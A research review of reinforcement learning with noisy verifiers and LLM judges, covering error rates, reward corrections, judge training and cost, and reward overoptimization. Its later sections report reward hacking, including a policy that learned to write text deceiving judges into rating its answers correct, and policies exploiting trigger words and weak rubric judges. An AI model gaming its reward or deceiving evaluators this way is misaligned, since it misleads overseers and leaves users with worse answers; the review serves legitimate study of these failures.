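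The title of Zhu and Kang's 2026 paper, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with an answer key made up of wrong answers that the same model had given earlier. Previous researchers had used such data and found that training still worked surprisingly well. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in that data were correct, and removed them.

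When every listed answer was wrong, the trained policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a policy trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a policy rewarded only for putting the answer in the required format. Averaged over several tests, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The difference between the two studies becomes clear when J is computed for each question separately. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so at a rate of 30 per cent J was 0.4 on every question. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question, every time. The false negative rate is 1, so

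J = 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the listed wrong answer, and here it often did, because the answers were its own. During training it earned rewards 149 per cent higher on average than with the correct key. What a policy learns from correctly labelled questions carries over to others, which may be why 10 per cent of wrong answers cost only 1.5 points.

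*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the same point in general terms, that a label influences training only if the policy can produce answers that match it. One of Zhu and Kang's results fits this less well. When they replaced the listed answers with random numbers, J should have been close to zero because the policy would rarely match them, but the policy became worse than it was before training. A possible reason is that a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, which strongly reinforces whatever that answer contained.

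Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62 per cent of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

A judge makes this kind of error when it has a wrong reference answer or lacks a fact. For example, the judges in Yue and Vance's experiment tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. Averaging a judge's error rates over all questions hides such cases, because the overall J can be well above zero while J is negative on a whole topic.

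### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly, and then added known faults to the check. Each run had up to 500 steps and four rollouts per question. The table gives the share of new questions that the trained models answered correctly.

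| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
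| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though randomly rejecting half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points. Systematic false negatives, where the judge consistently rejected a certain kind of correct answer, did little harm because the policies learned to avoid the formula mark that triggered the rejections. Systematic false positives, where it consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, either made the policy plateau early or destroyed its ability.

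The verifier that accepted near misses shows how a plateau develops. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. The false positive rate was almost 1, so J was near zero and the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, which lowered the initial error rate, but the trained policies were worse. The one-sided reward probably pushed them towards consistently high or low answers.

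The two trigger words had different effects because they led the policy to write different kinds of answers. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" began its answers with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" learned to write text that looked like computer code, followed by a made-up result. The collapse occurred even though the initial false positive rate was very low, so a developer who measured J before training would have found it close to 1.

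Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is 1 if it appears only in the two correct answers and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones.

They then trained a separate OLMo policy for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four examples show the pattern:

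| Phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in good solutions, so they spread along with correct arithmetic and produced a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad for accuracy as "reason step by" but only half as common. It would appear in about 22 per cent of groups of four answers, compared with about 42 per cent for "reason step by". Training reinforced ordinary correct answers before "let me verify" could spread.

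If the model being trained never produces the text that triggers a judge's mistake, the mistake doesn't affect training. For example, an instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python", so it learned as if the verifier were perfect.

The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A rough calculation helps to explain this. If answers with the trigger are always wrong and the verifier accepts a share q of them, their average reward is q. The average reward for answers without the trigger is the policy's accuracy. When q is 0.5, answers without the trigger get more reward once the policy is right more than half the time, but when q is 1 they never do.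 By the same reasoning, a phrase that fools a judge under only some of its prompts should be harder for a policy to learn.

Policies can learn to avoid even extreme false negatives. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But if a judge rejects every answer on some subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing on that subject.

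With the exact check at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact check at every second step. In most cases the policies still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

The broad pattern held in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but these experiments used artificial triggers on a single task. Real judges also have exploitable weaknesses, though natural false positives don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked the incorrect programs that weak test suites accepted while three families of models trained on those suites. The share of false positives did not grow in any family. The tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average, so J was well above zero. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly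 on tasks that an audit could have identified beforehand.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones. For the strong models, its J is above zero only if it rejects fewer than 17 per cent of their correct answers.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

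A developer who knows the two rates can compute a corrected reward:

r_corrected = (r − FPR) / J

For the MATH-500 verifier, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502, or 1.32, and a rejected one gets −0.336/0.502, or −0.67. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

The correction changes nothing in standard GRPO, because shifting and rescaling every reward leaves the advantages the same. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip dividing by the spread of the rewards or divide by an estimate of the true spread. If the division is skipped, the correction multiplies the reward's part of the update by 1/J, which restores the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. It also multiplies the random errors by 1/J, so they become ten times as large when J is 0.1.

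The team estimated the rates by setting aside a fifth of the training questions and altering half of the correct answers to make them wrong. The correction raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics in all four comparisons with two conventional reward models as verifiers and no division by the spread. The largest gain was from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent, and the others were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. The gains on programming problems were 1.5 and 0.1 points, with a reward model that accepted 53 per cent of wrong programs.

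Chance could account for some of these gains. By the team's own argument, correcting the rewards should make no difference if GRPO's usual division is kept, but when they tried this in another comparison, accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent with one of the reward models. The fall more likely shows how much results vary between runs, though the team interprets it as evidence that this partial correction does harm.

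*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction uses both error rates, as the formula above does. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate and remained stable under heavier noise. To estimate that rate during training, a small language model rechecks some answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain over the plain rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

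Neither kind of correction helps when error rates differ from question to question in ways the developer can't see. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data where half of the listed answers were the model's own mistakes. Even when they gave the correction the true share of wrong labels, the policy did no better than with ordinary GRPO. J is negative on the mislabelled questions, where a correction based on the average error rates still pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested these corrections against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

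### Checking rejected answers again

A developer can also reduce the errors themselves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 per cent of them were correct. These answers typically gave the same result as the key in different words, formats or notation.

These false negatives remove whole groups of answers from training. Early in one run, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50 per cent of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35 per cent. The policy had therefore solved 15 per cent of the prompts at least once without earning any reward.

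TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker rejects. It raised pass rates by up to 10 per cent on a test with answers that are hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi put the average gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6 per cent longer.

A second check of this kind can only add acceptances, so it lowers the false negative rate but may raise the false positive rate. Suppose it accepts a share s of the correct answers it sees and a share b of the wrong ones. Then J changes by

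s × FNR − b × (1 − FPR)

On MATH-500, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If the second check accepts 80 per cent of the wrongly rejected answers and 5 per cent of the wrong answers, J rises from 0.90 to 0.93. If it accepts 10 per cent of the wrong answers instead, J falls to 0.88. A second check is least likely to raise J when the first checker is already good, because few correct answers are left to recover.

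Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's own false positive rate, so we can't tell how close it comes to that limit. A small rise in J could also do more harm than good if the policy can exploit the new false positives, because a rule-based checker that accepts no wrong answers gives the policy nothing to exploit.

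## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match known labels on a fixed set of answers. They have found several ways to make judges more accurate. But a more accurate judge may not improve the model trained with it, and many studies of judges don't test whether it does.

### Training a judge on known answers

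The simplest way to get a better judge is to prompt a stronger model. PPE Correctness tests judges on 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, in subjects like mathematics and coding. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With prompting alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.7 per cent, Llama-3.3-70B 65.7, and Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, 66.5.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, turned judging into a task with right answers, so that GRPO could train a judge like any other policy. They collected 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. The other 17,000 prompts came from real conversations and had no correct answer, so a model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version. That answer served as the worse one because it responded to something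 the user didn't ask.

The judge then reads a prompt and its two answers, reasons in writing, and names the better one. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the judge gets six of eight attempts at a pair right, the right attempts have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. Training therefore makes the reasoning behind the right verdicts more likely, without anyone having to label that reasoning.

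Each pair also appears in both orders in the same batch. The judge receives a consistency reward only if it picks the right answer both times, which discourages it from favouring an answer because of its position.

This training raised Qwen3-32B from 66.5 to 76.8 per cent on PPE Correctness. The judge also learned from the same pairs to rate single answers from 0 to 10, receiving a reward of 1 whenever it rated the better answer higher. Its accuracy on pairs fell to 67.0 per cent when it had to pick the better answer in both orders for a verdict to count as correct. When it rated answers singly, it gave the better answer the higher rating in 70.6 per cent of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 10.5 per cent.

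In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to imitate examples of good reasoning before using reinforcement learning on known preferences. They selected 707 varied pairs from 10,000 labelled ones, all of which judges had got wrong at least once in three tries, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning. The best 32-billion-parameter judge scored 90.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 86.5 for the prompted model. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, imitation raised the score from 68.8 to 76.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1.

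Judges make some errors because they can't check everything reliably by reading. For example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words, and a judge that only writes text counts 392 words in a poem of 321. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run short Python programs for such checks. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 if the format is also correct and the code runs without errors, and 0.1 otherwise.

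Access to Python alone barely improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PPE Correctness. It scored 65.5 per cent as an ordinary judge, 65.7 with Python but no training, and 75.7 after training. Judges trained without tools did slightly better on chat and safety questions, where there is little to compute. The team used TIR-Judge to choose the best of several existing answers and left policy training to future work.

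### Matching the judge to the policy

Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes RLLM, which uses the J1 recipe to train a judge on answers from the policy it will grade. The policy writes these answers before its training begins, and a teacher model scores them. The judge gets a reward of 1 when its score matches the teacher's and 0 when it doesn't. The trained judge then supplies the reward for training the policy.

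Meta trained three judges this way, all starting from Qwen3-32B. One learned from answers by the policy (Qwen3-1.7B), one from answers by a weaker Llama model, and one from answers by the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each judge became more accurate on new answers from the model it had learned from, but only the judge that learned from the policy's own answers trained a better policy.

Training raised the 32B judge's accuracy by 10 points but did not improve a 1.7B judge's. Using the trained 32B judge also produced better policies than using GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that Meta prompted but did not train.

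### Letting the policy judge itself

A policy that grades its own answers saves the developer from running a second model, and its judging can improve during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on three kinds of task at once. It solved problems that a rule could check, answered open-ended prompts and scored its own answers, and ranked sets of answers whose correct order was already known. The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ:

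τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four answers make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed earns (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The finished model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for a separately trained judge. It also solved 16.46 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 12.08 per cent for a policy trained with that judge.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used no outside labels. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to each prompt and compares all six pairs four times, swapping their order half the time. Each answer's reward is based on the share of comparisons it wins. Each comparison also earns a reward if its winner ranks above its loser overall. Only comparisons between answers of similar length count, and a shorter winner earns more. After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.37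 to 59.90 per cent.

SERL rewards a model's judgments for being consistent, whether or not they are correct. A model that always preferred the more flattering answer would be perfectly consistent and earn the full reward. URPO's ranked answers provide some protection against this, while SERL's length rule protects only against a preference for long answers.

### Twelve judges, one training recipe

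These methods change the judge's training, format and data together, so they can't isolate the effect of its accuracy. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) came closer in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* by swapping the judge while keeping the training recipe fixed. Their study used the errors that real judges make, whereas Plesner's earlier experiments artificially inverted test results.

The team screened 52 models as judges of Qwen3-8B's answers to difficult HealthBench questions and measured their accuracy against labels from Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy ranged from 50.9 to 95.5 per cent, and Opus itself scored highest, at a cheaper setting. The team chose 12 of the models for training, from small open ones to expensive proprietary ones.

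The team then used each judge's verdicts as the reward for training Qwen3 policies with GRPO, in groups of eight rollouts. They trained three sizes of policy on 3,600 HealthBench prompts, and the 8B size on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics. They scored the trained policies by averaging grades from three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

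The table shows results on a mixture of difficult and ordinary HealthBench questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which is high only if most of the judge's "met" verdicts match the references and the judge finds most of the criteria marked met in the references. Dashes mark missing results.

| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
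| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
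| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more than Grok 4.20 did (0.81 against 0.71), but the 8B policy it trained scored lower (0.37 against 0.46). Grok's agreement figures for the mixture of questions are identical to its figures for the difficult questions alone, so the 0.71 may not describe the mixture. On the difficult questions, GPT-OSS-20B also had higher agreement (0.78 against 0.71) and trained the worse policy (0.28 against 0.32).

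PRBench has a similar case on financial questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the second most accurate of eight judges, at 90 per cent, but the policy trained with it scored 0.38. Policies trained with six other judges, whose accuracies ranged from 81 to 91 per cent, scored 0.45 or 0.46. The untrained policy scored 0.23. The 5,000-token limit on answers may have contributed, because it was cutting off 96 per cent of answers by the end of the GPT-OSS-120B run.

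The study has no controlled repeats, and its HealthBench scores come from only 100 difficult and 40 ordinary questions. Gaps of a few points between policies may therefore be due to chance. Differences in agreement near the top of the table are also hard to interpret, because the references sometimes disagree with each other. Any two references gave the same verdict on 84 to 91 per cent of criteria, and Gemma 4 31B agreed with the references on 86 per cent.

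A judge's accuracy still partly predicted how well its policy scored. Plesner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the policies' scores, leaving out the failed Qwen3 8B judge. Accuracy accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation associated with the choice of judge, and F1 for 47 per cent. When they looked only at 8B policies and included the failed judge, no measure of agreement accounted for more than about a tenth. A judge's consistency when it graded the same answer again was almost no use for predicting how well its policy would score.

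### What grading costs

A full HealthBench run of 100 steps requires grades for about 96,000 rollouts. At the prices the team recorded, the bill depends enormously on the judge:

| Judge | Per 1,000 answers | Per 96,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | $8 |

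The references checked one criterion per call and the training judges checked up to three, but this explains only a small part of the difference in cost. Opus used about four times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, so most of the saving comes from the lower price per token. Actual bills would change as the policy's answers grow longer.

Across medicine, law and finance, the 8B policy trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge achieved 95 per cent of the largest improvement over the untrained policy that any judge produced. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8 per cent less than grading with the references.

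That saving makes the cheap judge look better than it should, because the study didn't train a policy with a reference judge, and one might have produced a better policy than any in the study. Grok 4.20 is a fairer comparison because it was used to train policies. In the screening test, Gemma 4 26B cost about a tenth as much as Grok.

The team also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies did best, which a developer starting a project can't do. A developer could instead choose the cheapest judge with at least 80 per cent accuracy. That rule captured 82 per cent of the gain on average, but only 46 per cent on the HealthBench mixture. Choosing the cheapest judge in the pool, regardless of accuracy, also captured 82 per cent. The best of the team's rules based on agreement and cost captured 88 per cent.

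These percentages exclude the smaller policies, which gained much less. On the HealthBench mixture, five of the 11 judges that trained the 1.7B policy lowered its score by at least one point, not counting the two outright failures. Even the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, may have made the policy worse on ordinary questions. Those questions carry 8/13 of the weight in the mixed score, which implies that the policy's score on them fell from about 0.42 to 0.37 while its score on difficult questions rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

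### Two judges that failed

LFM2 24B was barely better than guessing as a judge. Its published figures on difficult HealthBench questions imply a signal factor J of about 0.1. The 8B policy still improved on those questions, from 0.16 to 0.21, as the theory of random errors would predict for a J slightly above zero. The 1.7B policy collapsed, and its answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

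The failure of Qwen3 8B is harder to explain, because its J on the difficult questions was between 0.5 and 0.6, about the same as Grok 4.20's. Yet the 8B policy scored 0.08 after training with Qwen3 8B as the judge and 0.32 with Grok.

Self-judging can't fully explain why the policies ended up below their starting scores, because this also happened to the 4B and 1.7B policies, and Qwen3 8B was grading its own answers only when it trained the 8B policy. Plesner and colleagues leave the cause open. One untested possibility is that the judge sometimes failed to return a usable verdict, as it did on 8.2 per cent of criteria during screening. If that happened more often with long answers, and a missing verdict counted as a failed criterion, training would have favoured answers too short to be useful.

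SERL successfully trained the same base model using the model as its own judge. The judge compared two answers at a time instead of checking medical criteria, and each reward combined many comparisons. A model may therefore be a usable judge in one format and a harmful one in another.

### Is there a minimum accuracy?

*VerifyBench* (2025), a test for judges that compare an answer with a reference answer, suggests that a judge must reach a certain accuracy before it helps training. Judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the model being trained worse, while those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

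Gemma 4 26B would fail that standard. It matched the references on only 78 per cent of criteria in the HealthBench mixture, yet training with it as the judge produced one of the best 8B policies. A VerifyBench judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, so a single error reverses the reward. A HealthBench answer has about 11 criteria, and a wrong verdict on one of them shifts the total only slightly. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and a threshold for one kind of judge doesn't carry over to another.

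A judge's criteria may matter as much as its accuracy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that weighted checklists trained better policies than conventional reward models. The comparison is between two kinds of reward, so it doesn't show how a more accurate judge would affect either.

### Why accuracy misses what training uses

GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts in a group. Accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally, whether or not it changes those differences.

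Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and four rollouts truly meet 7, 6, 5 and 4 of them. Judge A is 90 per cent accurate, with one mistake on each rollout. It wrongly rejects one criterion for each of the two better rollouts and wrongly accepts one for each of the two worse rollouts. Judge B is 80 per cent accurate because it wrongly accepts the same two criteria for every rollout.

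| True total | True advantage | Judge A's total | Advantage from A | Judge B's total | Advantage from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.34 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 5 | −1 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −0.45 | 6 | 1 | 7 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −1.34 | 5 | −1 | 6 | −1.34 |

Judge B trains the policy exactly as a perfect judge would. Judge A is more accurate, but it pushes the policy away from the second-best rollout and towards the third-best. An error on a criterion worth 10 points also distorts the reward more than an error on one worth 1 point, but accuracy counts both errors equally. Accuracy also ignores ties, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B's ratings generally trained better policies than its true-or-false verdicts in the comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

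The answers also change during training. Teams normally test judges on answers that the policy wrote beforehand, or on answers by other models. During the PRBench runs, the policies' average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900. A judge's accuracy on the early answers may not hold for answers more than twice as long. Meta's experiment shows that a judge's improvement can become useless just because a different model wrote the answers.

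### What to measure instead

A more relevant test compares the advantages a judge produces with those from a reference judge, on groups of answers from the policy itself. For a group of G rollouts, the agreement is

c = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ(judge) × Aᵢ(reference)

This is the correlation between the two sets of rewards within the group. It is 1 if both judges would train the policy identically and negative if they would push it in broadly opposite directions. In the example, with the true totals as the reference, Judge A scores 0.45 and Judge B scores 1. If the training judge gives every rollout in a group the same reward, that group should count as 0, because the policy learns nothing from it.

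A team could sample eight answers to each of 100 training prompts and have the reference grade all 800, which would cost about $107 at the price recorded for Claude Opus 4.6. The candidate judges should grade the same answers with the settings planned for training, including the number of criteria per call, and the team should record how often each judge returns no verdict. Repeating the test on answers from later in training would show whether a judge is getting worse as the policy changes.

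Plesner and colleagues identify the mismatch between accuracy and advantages, but they don't test a measure like this one, so nobody knows how well it predicts the quality of the trained policy. The measure also can't detect errors that the candidate shares with the reference. Short training runs with two or three promising judges are a more direct test, and grading with a judge as cheap as Gemma adds little to their cost. The team should grade the resulting policies with a judge from a different model family than the training judge, because in the medical experiment with weighted sums a related judge missed most of the decline. It should also track answer length and the share of answers cut off at the length limit.

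## What happens when the trained model learns to please the judge?

The judge's score nearly always rises during training, and at first the answers usually get better too. If training goes on long enough, the trained model often learns to raise its score in ways that don't help the user. An independent measure of quality then stalls or falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent. It then fell while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a similar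 run on science questions, the reference judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

A gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be more lenient. But a constant difference in leniency can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. The reference judge's errors could still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

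The test with a reference judge comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with conventional reward models. They let one fixed reward model stand in for human raters and used its preferences to train other reward models, which then supplied the reward for a policy. Because the fixed model defined quality in this experiment, they could measure exactly when the two scores parted. In reinforcement learning, the reference score followed

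R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the original policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model used in training. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their scores peaked at about the same distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also occurs in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

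### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied Gao's test to language model judges. The team, from Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 existing answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to give the score directly. Others learned to reason first, by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then practising with GRPO. Their reward for a score ŝ, when the reference judge had given s, was

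r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

so a judge that was off by 3 points still earned 0.89. An invalid score earned −1.

The team then trained three small policies for up to 1,200 steps, using the judge's expected score as the reward. A reasoning judge needed 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy did.

The policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size tested, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most eventually received the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With larger training judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later.

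Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to 9, but this time the reference judge kept raising its scores too, so the training had succeeded by Gao's test. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled judges into treating its answer as the right one. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores even when instructed to look for manipulation, and several rounds of changes to the instructions didn't help.

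The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing its win rate was 89.6 per cent after a correction for style, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and close to o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's hard technical prompts it scored only 39.1. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 in creative writing and 86.2 on the hard prompts, again through deception. Policies trained from the other two base models did not score as well. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones might detect the deception.

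Liu and colleagues varied the training judge to find out what made the difference. An agreement score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
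| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitation, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitation, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, imitation, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The successful judges all used long reasoning copied from the reference judge. Agreement with the reference judge doesn't explain their success. The 14B judge given rubrics that the reference judge had written for each prompt agreed with the reference more than any other judge, and policies still exploited it. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite results.

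A small judge that copies a large judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, in which case an answer that fools the small judge is likely to fool the large one. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that policies trained with the other judges fooled only the training judge. If it is right, a reference judge is a poor check on any judge that learned from it. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so even using an independent judge does not fully protect against this. Such shared errors also limit panels of judges.

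Reasoning judges seem harder to exploit, since the policies needed many hundreds of steps to find an exploit that worked. But the one they found was more dangerous because the usual check did not detect it.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI examine reward hacking one criterion at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training reward and the reference reward came from differences in the judges' verdicts.

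Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. They computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference judges all reject only the one weighted 5, the rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

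| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge. The rate can go up even if the policy finds no new ways to exploit the judge, because once it has made the easy improvements, a larger share of the new credit comes from the judge's mistakes. But the medical policy's answers also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench. With the weak judge, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still rising at the final check, at 0.316.

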